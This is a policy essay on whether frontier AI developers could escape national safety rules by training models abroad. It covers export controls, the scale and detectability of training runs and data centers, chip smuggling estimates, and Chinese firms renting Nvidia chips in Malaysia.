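The author thinks a secret departure is close to impossible. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about it, and the banks, shippers and cloud companies that helped would be breaking the law too. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would have to move millions. One million H100 chips would cost about $30 billion and draw 1.4 gigawatts. The chips also sit in a small number of data centers, so the government knows where to look. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed checking chips' locations electronically, and Nvidia has built the technology to do it.

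But millions of chips is the size of a company's whole fleet, including the chips that serve customers, and regulatory arbitrage might need far fewer. Smugglers could move the 35,000 H100s for a single run of 10^26 FLOP in a dozen batches of 3,000. The secrecy argument is therefore much stronger against moving a company than against one forbidden run of that size. A well-known American developer would still be badly placed to try such a run, since the government watches it closely and its leaders could go to prison.

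The company could instead abandon what it has in America and start again. The author thinks it would then lose its position unless it was already far ahead of everyone else. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the United States, though the author found no good estimate of where each developer's computing takes place. Replacement chips would also be hard to buy. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, but it depends on American equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied the company. If the company left its model weights behind, it would have to train its models again. If it took them, investigators would notice that a very capable model had appeared abroad without a long training run.

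Investors would also be scarce outside the United States. One reader of the essay, citing Crunchbase, put American venture investment in 2025 at $340 billion, compared with $58 billion in Europe. Another pointed out that over two or more years, the location of today's chips matters little compared with where companies install new ones. The argument that developers cannot leave therefore depends mainly on how long the United States can decide who gets new chips.

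A clinic can leave because it needs nothing that its home state controls. In theory, a president could use IEEPA to block an American's payment to a clinic in Dubai. But no president has declared an emergency over fertility treatment, and a freeze would do little against a company that needs only a few million dollars and could raise the money abroad. The Broad Institute's patent licences for CRISPR are the nearest equivalent to chip controls, but they are private contracts that customs officers do not enforce.

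### Whether a president would use the powers

The author compares a frontier developer's departure to Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, announcing a move to Canada, which would dominate the news for weeks and make officials fear that other companies and investors might follow. The AI Action Plan calls American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and the Biden administration used similar language about chips. The government has also taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The author thinks moving to an ally would not help much, because Washington has pressed allies over chip exports to China and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

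Events in 2026 support this view. The June letter shows that officials will use export law against an American developer over a safety dispute. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other tools on AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Trump also threatened to tax US companies that build data centers overseas, though he said of them, "If they do that, they can", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*.

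Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it. Wang and Gewirtz report that the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale. A determined home government can evidently still exert power over a company that has moved, at least when some of its staff or founders are still within that government's reach.

Readers of the Redwood essay objected that Washington has been allowing the spread of AI computing. The president has approved sales of Nvidia chips to China, and American companies are building large data centers in the Gulf. The author accepted this as fair but weak evidence that the administration is more permissive than the essay assumes, and gave three reasons why a departure would be different:

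- Chip sales benefit American companies, whose profits and jobs stay in the country, whereas a departing developer takes them away.
- Officials can defend exports as a way to make other countries depend on American technology. They have no such defence for letting a company's headquarters go.
- The government can stop selling chips later if AI becomes more important to national security, but it would struggle to bring a company back.

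The reply works well against a sudden exit but less well against a gradual one. If an American developer rents more and more of its capacity in the Gulf, Nvidia still makes the sale and the company's headquarters stays at home. Officials can say that the host now depends on American technology, and at each stage they can tell themselves that they could still stop the move. The author expects a gradual departure to provoke a backlash too, and cites a Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States. The Trump administration has rescinded that rule. But in November 2026 it tightened another, so that data centers anywhere in the world must hold an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. An American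 developer could still rent the chips under that rule.

### What happens to the threat to leave

If a company cannot leave, legislators need not fear that it will. A simple calculation shows why the government's power doesn't have to be certain. Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $1 billion and moving abroad would cost $500 million. If the government blocks the move, the company loses American chips, accounts and customers worth $100 billion. Let *q* be the probability of a block. In billions of dollars, leaving pays only if

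(1 − *q*) × 1 − 0.5 − 100*q* > 0,

which means that *q* must be below about 0.5%. Nobody who has watched Washington in 2026 would put it that low.

A rule that threatened the company's whole business would change the calculation. If a cap on training would cost the company $100 billion, and a blocked departure would cost it another $100 billion, then leaving is worthwhile when *q*, the probability of a block, is below about 50%. The author thinks a block is more likely than that, so the company should still stay, but it would gain much more from finding a president who might let it leave.

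Companies that cannot leave the country can still make other threats. The president's powers over foreign commerce do not stop a developer from moving from California to Texas, so companies can still credibly warn a state legislature that they will leave. A company can also hold back products or build its next data center in another country. And it can still argue, as OpenAI did in 2025, that American rules help Chinese rivals, since that argument does not depend on anyone moving.

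The author adds that stopping a company from leaving is much easier than nationalizing it. A president cannot seize private property without authorization from Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed a seizure have expired.

### Moves that the president would not block

The essay is about a company trying to escape the American government altogether, but avoiding a single rule can be much easier. A developer could keep its headquarters in San Francisco, train a model in a data center abroad with the administration's approval, and bring the weights home. The president would keep all his leverage over the company, but a law that applied only to training on American soil would not cover the run. American companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty already operate data centers in other countries, and building abroad is ordinary business unless a president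 objects.

The argument also leaves out developers based outside the United States, such as Mistral and the leading Chinese developer DeepSeek. Washington can make it harder for them to get chips, but stopping companies from leaving the country would not bring these developers under American safety law.

Finally, neither export controls nor IEEPA requires the president to stop a developer from leaving. If a state capped the size of training runs, or Congress did so over the president's objections, developers would have the best chance of leaving under a president who also opposed the cap. He could approve the foreign data center and decline to freeze the developer's assets.

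## How large and how visible a frontier training run is

Even with the president's approval, an American developer that wanted to train its next model abroad would need a building with enough chips and electricity. Lawmakers who wanted their rules to cover the foreign run would need to know that it was happening. A larger run has fewer possible hosts and is harder to keep secret.

### The largest runs and the largest sites

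Developers seldom publish how much computation they use, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold for California's and New York's laws. It also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so there has probably been a larger run since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that one of 2026's models, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

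In March 2025 the most powerful known AI supercomputer was Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that it had 200,000 chips, that its hardware cost $7 billion, and that it needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. Across some 500 systems, they found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019, while their cost and power needs had doubled every year. About half of the gain in performance came from using more chips and half from using better ones. If the trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

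Growth since then has roughly followed that path. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts available for its computers in November. Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, had 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. About four in five of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

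Sites use different chips, so researchers convert the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. These figures are approximate. Epoch AI (2026) gives 1.5 million for the largest site. The same week, it published a comparison of Colossus 2 with a Chinese site, in which it describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest but implies a figure of about 1.2 million.

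Building at this scale costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works for the rest. Quartz (2026) reported that the four largest cloud companies raised their capital spending from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. Most of this money pays for many training runs and for inference, so these totals are not the cost of training one model.

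### What one run needs

Suppose a developer wants to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in 100 days on H100s. Assume that each chip averages 40% of its 16-bit peak of 990 trillion operations a second, somewhat better than the usual third. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would need about 146,000 chips for 100 days. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 220 megawatts. The hardware would cost about $5 billion at Colossus's prices. Renting it for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $700 million, more than 20 times what Preventive has raised. These figures exclude failed runs and the smaller experiments that come before the main run.

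The chips and power a run needs depend heavily on how long the developer is willing to wait. If the run lasted a year, about 40,000 chips drawing 60 megawatts would be enough. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier runs are getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI doubts that developers will go beyond a year. A developer that waits that long releases a model based on year-old ideas, while a rival using 100-day runs could have trained three models.

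Most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch AI can tell, and an H100 processes these twice as fast. At the same 40% of peak, the 100-day run would then need about 73,000 chips and 110 megawatts. A larger run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would need 380,000 chips and 570 megawatts on the original assumptions.

Even 60 megawatts would supply about 50,000 households, whereas the medical work that moved abroad fits in a few rooms.

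| | Frontier AI training | Embryo editing and stem-cell treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The job | Epoch AI: about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 | One pregnancy, or one patient's treatment |
| Equipment | 146,000 H100s in the example; Pilz and colleagues: 200,000 chips at Colossus in March 2025 | An incubator, a microscope and a tank of liquid nitrogen at Origin Genomics |
| Electricity | 220 megawatts in the example; Epoch AI: 1,037 megawatts for the computers at New Carlisle | An ordinary building's supply |
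| Money | $700 million to rent the chips in the example; Pilz and colleagues: $7 billion for Colossus's hardware | Preventive's $30 million; roughly $1,500 to $3,700 for a stem-cell session in Tijuana |
| Where the capacity is | Epoch AI: 72% in the United States and about 10% in China | IVF clinics in most countries; 76 clinics selling stem-cell and similar treatments in Tijuana alone |

### Which countries could host one

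A run of this size would use less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. But the developer needs those chips in one place or a few well-connected places, and most of the world's capacity is in the United States.

Estimates made by different methods put the American share of AI computing power at roughly three quarters. Pilz and colleagues added up the systems in their dataset and found about 75% of the performance in the United States and 15% in China. They had data on only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but believed the distribution was representative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate from customs records: since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

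The Chinese figures are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but this counts computing power by owner, not by location, and leaves out smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as a lower bound because outsiders can see little of the country's computing infrastructure.

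If Epoch AI's customs shares apply to Stanford's total, the rest of the world has about three million H100-equivalents, about 20 times what the example needs. A few years ago, hardly any of the computing power there would have suited frontier training. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed the six largest public cloud providers in October 2023. Thirty countries had a cloud region (a cluster of data centers that customers can choose) with graphics chips suitable for AI. The Netherlands was the only country outside the United States that offered the H100, then the newest chip. The survey doesn't include the number of chips in each region, because the providers keep it secret.

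Large sites have since opened elsewhere. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed a campus in Johor, Malaysia, with an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice what the example needs. DayOne, which runs it, was on course to reach 490,000 by October. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, had about 130,000, and Oracle's on the Indonesian island of Batam had 84,000. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates was due to have 250,000 by December. These figures don't show whether the chips are available to rent, but at least one country outside the United States and China already has a big enough site.

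Electricity supply further limits which countries could host a run. Epoch AI (2025) calculates that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the American grid, 2.5% of China's and 90% of Britain's. The 220 megawatts in the example would therefore be less than 1% of British demand. A medium-sized country can power one such run, though few could power several sites the size of New Carlisle. Very small hosts could not power even one. The Cayman Islands could accept a stem-cell company's subsidiary, but a 220-megawatt data center would use more electricity than all the islands' homes and businesses do at peak demand.

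### How outsiders find a data center

Epoch AI's researchers look for data centers using mostly public evidence, which shows how much anyone can learn without a government's powers. They start from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and earlier lists. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

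Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. It has cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

The researchers can also estimate the number of chips from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. They count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment, and divide the result by the power that each chip and its server need. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow rate in the building's permit implies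 almost exactly the same capacity.

Permits are useful even without other evidence. American data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the number of generators, the owner's name, the address and sometimes blueprints. Grid operators also publish information, and in 2024 MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported large new demands for electricity, many of them from data centers. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Such estimates can be badly wrong when researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

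Researchers can also use public evidence to estimate the size of a data center in a country that publishes little, though less precisely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. The estimate combines satellite images and cooling equipment with company disclosures and what researchers know about Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

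Researchers can also count the chips before anyone installs them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database of chip sales, drawn from financial reports and company disclosures, and one of imports, drawn from customs records. A handful of companies sell most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of global AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, and TSMC makes almost every leading chip. This concentration makes the total fairly easy to count and gives the US government much of its control over chip sales.

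Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build on average, according to Epoch AI, and the initial land clearing is visible in satellite images. A government watching for foreign data centers would therefore have many months' notice. The operators of a large data center cannot keep its location secret, the way Origin Genomics did with its address. Iran, for example, has published a map of one in the Gulf.

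### What outsiders miss

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30–78%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and focuses on those that will have at least 100 megawatts when complete. Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller sites are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing power. Intelligence agencies presumably find more, since they have better satellites than a non-profit and can intercept messages and recruit informants.

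It is much harder to learn what a known data center is doing. Developers rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon under contracts that are often secret, and a site can serve several customers at once. Epoch AI argues that most of the world's AI computing power probably isn't used for frontier AI. A training run could therefore share a well-known building with ordinary commercial work, and satellite images would not show the difference. Proving where a developer trained a model is hard even in court, as Getty Images found when it sued Stability AI.

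For regulatory arbitrage, whether a government can detect the training run matters more than whether it can see the building. A developer that wanted to avoid its home country's rules would probably rent space in an existing data center, because building one takes two years. The home government could easily learn that the data center existed, but it would need the operator's records, the host government's help or an informant to learn about the run. Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model, so an informant is more likely than at a fertility clinic with a staff of ten.

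Researchers have published little on how much computing power a state could hide altogether. The nearest estimates are of chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all AI computing power in China. It used two methods. One started from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false claims and unreported cases. The other started from the vendors who resell the chips in China and how many each one sells. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially.

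Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but customs records can also differ for innocent reasons.

The median estimate is more than four times the number of chips in the worked example. A state could evidently acquire enough chips for a frontier run without anyone outside knowing exactly where they went. But the estimate covers many buyers over several years, and doesn't measure how many of the chips are in one place. A state that gathered 146,000 of them for a run would still have to supply 220 megawatts and remove the heat.

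### Why last year's frontier is easier to move

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation every year, as researchers find better training methods and clean up their data. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. Chips are also improving, and Pilz and colleagues found that the leading supercomputers performed 1.34 times as much computation per watt each year.

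If both trends continued for two years after the example run, three halvings would reduce the compute needed from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 6 × 10^25. The run would then need only about 18,000 H100s, drawing 27 megawatts, and newer chips would cut the power to about 15 megawatts. Many more countries and companies could run a cluster of that size, which is a fraction of the size that Epoch AI tries to track. The two trends may not hold so neatly, since a method that helps a small model does not always help a large one.

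The number of developers who can reach a given size is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. On current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, counting only notable, publicly announced models.

Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4, got comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers had selected and cleaned its training data carefully. Those benchmarks don't cover everything Grok 4 can do, and a model with 90 times fewer weights doesn't necessarily take 90 times less computation to train. Still, the result suggests that the size of a training run is an imperfect guide to what the model can do.

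The price of running models has fallen more sharply, but a country that can run a model cheaply can't necessarily train one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford's finding that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI finds that inference prices at a fixed level of performance fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Gomes points out that these savings apply to models somebody has already trained, and that the hardware for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated.

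How much falling training costs help developers evade rules by moving abroad depends on what a government is trying to prevent. If it wants to stop anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, moving abroad will get easier every year after the first such model appears. If it wants to slow the most advanced developers, falling costs help them much less, because a company that waits two years for a cheaper run abroad will have lost its lead and will need a larger run to regain it.

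### Spreading a run over several sites

A developer doesn't have to put all its chips in one building. Epoch AI notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Pilz and colleagues expect more companies to do this, because few places can supply several gigawatts to a single site. These companies use fast links to connect large data centers that they own or rent. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a 2025 design by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov in which 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable would join 23 large data centers. Together they would still draw 10 gigawatts.

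Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of chips the developer needs. If the example run of 146,000 chips and 220 megawatts were split evenly across ten sites, each would hold about 14,600 chips and draw 22 megawatts. In practice the total would be somewhat higher, because the training methods that suit slower links between sites lose some efficiency. The developer would still have to buy or rent the chips from the same few suppliers, and would have to deal with ten operators, and perhaps several governments, instead of one.

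Some groups go further and train models over the ordinary internet, using computers owned by many participants. One of the largest public runs of this kind produced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. It was trained on roughly a trillion word-pieces. By a common estimate of six FLOP per weight per word-piece, the run took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, around a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Frontier training computation grows fivefold a year, so a thousandfold gap is a little over four years, which puts runs of this kind about where the frontier was in the early 2020s.

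Rahman expects rules that depend on spotting large clusters to become less reliable because of distributed training, and recommends that governments also track chips, examine financial records and encourage whistleblowers.

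## Chinese developers who trained models on chips in other countries

Chinese companies have already trained AI models abroad because of American rules rather than Chinese ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but for most of that time the rules did not clearly prohibit Chinese developers from renting the same chips in a third country.

### Four engineers and 80 terabytes

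In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025, *Wall Street Journal*) described the trip without naming the company. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. By June the engineers were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

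The team had spent more than eight weeks at home preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be difficult once the data was abroad. They carried the drives because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits a second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days. The company had already used the same data center in July 2024.

Some later accounts overstate the amount of data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reports 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in all. The original report gives 80 terabytes as the total, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive. No hard drive on sale in 2025 held close to 80 terabytes.

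Nvidia's AI servers usually contain eight chips, so 300 servers would have about 2,400. If these were H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, as in the earlier example of a run the size of Grok 4's, they would have performed about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a sixtieth of Grok 4's total and a twelfth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws. The chips would have drawn less than four megawatts and cost about $12 million to rent, less than half of what Preventive has raised. Huang and Lin reported neither the chip model nor the length of the run, so these figures are rough, but the run was clearly far from the frontier.

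### Malaysia's first response

Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the ministry added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under that law, and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions. The ministry also said that circumventing export controls was illegal and offered to help other governments monitor sensitive trade. China's foreign ministry said Chinese firms must obey local laws, and objected to countries pressing others to limit their cooperation with China.

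In July 2025 Malaysia introduced requirements for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). A company that rents chips in Malaysia and takes home only the model weights does not move any chips.

### From one trip to common practice

By November 2025, two of China's largest technology companies, Alibaba and ByteDance (TikTok's owner), were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to two people with direct knowledge who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The Irish Times republished the report as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Chinese companies typically leased space in data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, an arrangement that complied with American rules at the time.

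The sources said that offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That timing suggests the chip controls drove the move. So does the fact that DeepSeek, which had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the bans took effect, kept training in China. But the companies also had commercial reasons to use the region's data centers, since they serve overseas customers from them.

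Total spending on offshore training is unknown. Huang and Lin reported that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. But many of those chips were for customers from other countries.

Individual deals grew much larger. ByteDance planned to use about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips, through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, while Aolani said it was then operating with about $100 million of hardware. Nvidia had no objection and considered the deal legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. ByteDance was also discussing more capacity in Indonesia,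 according to The Decoder.

A B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so ByteDance's cluster would match about 90,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over five months, or reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Unnamed sources described the plan to the *Wall Street Journal* and said ByteDance would use the chips for AI research and development, but none of these reports confirms that Aolani installed all of them. Still, a Chinese developer could plan a frontier-sized cluster in Malaysia with Nvidia's knowledge.

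### Megaspeed

Much of what outsiders know about the sums involved comes from the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. It buys Nvidia chips, installs them in other companies' data centers and sells the computing power. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

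Megaspeed drew worldwide attention in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports about him and Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*, a condensed version of a Reuters story.

The same month, the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, at a data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL (summarized in *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*). Megaspeed had bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, and people familiar with the company described Alibaba as its main customer and financial backer. In Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, YTL called allegations that it had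 helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it supplied space, power, cooling and network connections under arrangements that complied with American and Malaysian rules.

Company filings support the financial link. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment as security to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

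Reuters then obtained internal Megaspeed records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. That total overstates the business, because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains. Some entries appear to describe the same machines from both sides. Speedmatrix ordered 249 of Nvidia's GB300 systems for $804 million, plus $136 million of components. The entries for Apex include a $1.1 billion agreement for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. A GB300 system normally has 72 chips, each capable of about 2.5 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, and

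249 × 72 × 2.5 = 44,820.

The match is exact, so Megaspeed was probably buying those systems to serve Alibaba. Similarly, Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and Apex had a $445 million agreement for the same number of computing modules.

The GB300 order equals about 45,000 H100s. The four largest orders for H100 and H200 servers add 6,516 servers, or about 52,000 chips at eight per server. Each of these chips counts as one H100 because the two models have the same peak speed. Together, the five orders come to about 97,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of what the Grok 4 example needs to finish in 100 days. But Reuters could not establish which orders the companies fulfilled, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone had obtained the export licences that some deals may have required. The chips were probably spread over several sites, and Alibaba could have used them for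 inference as well as training.

American investigators suspected Megaspeed of sending chips into China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and its agents visited the company with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. A Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today said that two Chinese firms had installed recent Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If Megaspeed did send chips to China, that was smuggling. Renting out chips in Johor requires no smuggling and is much closer to what fertility clinics abroad do.

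On November 23, 2026, the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Alibaba disputed Apex's listing and said it had never diverted chips in breach of American restrictions, according to Head Topics. The licence rule the Commerce Department announced a week earlier applies once a data center gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. The four engineers' employer had probably rented about three times that much.

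### Malaysia's disclosure law

Malaysia had good reason to keep its data centers busy. They have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and they made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wanted to know who operated each data center and where it was. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he said that some tenants had imported chips and then re-exported them. He did not object to Chinese customers using chips that stayed in the country. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law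 to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he told reporters that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix because he could not see which law applied if the company bought chips for its own data centers.

His government's position hardened within two weeks. After the American listing, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every data center operator not to host or serve the seven companies (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). By then the trade ministry was checking Speedmatrix with other agencies. In early December DayOne, which runs the large Johor campus described earlier, cut ties with Speedmatrix (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*).

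The planned law covers only chips subject to American export controls, and the government does not expect to put it before Parliament until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). In November the ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers. An analyst at MBSB Research said that most operators had promised their clients confidentiality, and that those renting out only space and power might not know who ultimately used the chips.

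The law would give Malaysia a rough idea of how much computing a building could do. A regulator enforcing a safety rule would also need to know whether a customer was training a model there and how large the run was, which none of the disclosures Johari listed would show.

### How closely this resembles medical travel

Like a couple visiting a foreign clinic, the engineers went to a country where the work was apparently legal, bought a service from a local business and returned with the result. The weights were easy to bring home, since several hundred gigabytes fit on one of the 60 drives. In the larger deals, staff may not need to travel. The *New York Times* reported that Alibaba and its customers used the Johor chips over a network.

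The trip was also cheap enough for a start-up, but frontier training is not. ByteDance's planned cluster would cost more than 80 times what Preventive has raised. Deals of that size involve contracts, loans and company filings, which reporters used to piece together Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed. That visibility did not stop Megaspeed, which was still recording billions of dollars of orders in 2025, after American officials opened their investigation in 2024.

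Malaysia depends more on another country than the medical hosts do. The chips in Johor came from an American company, while a clinic in Mexico can buy an incubator from many suppliers. When the US government listed Megaspeed, Malaysian officials and DayOne reacted within days. India closed its surrogacy business to foreigners after scandals at home, and no foreign supplier could have forced it to.

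The biggest difference from banned biomedicine is that the United States was limiting a rival's access to chips, while China had no objection to the training. The Chinese engineers had broken no Chinese rule on training, so they could take their model home openly. Doctors who go abroad to evade a ban, and parents who arrange surrogacy in defiance of Italian law, have to return to the country that imposed the ban. An American developer that trained abroad to avoid an American safety rule would likewise still be within reach of American officials.

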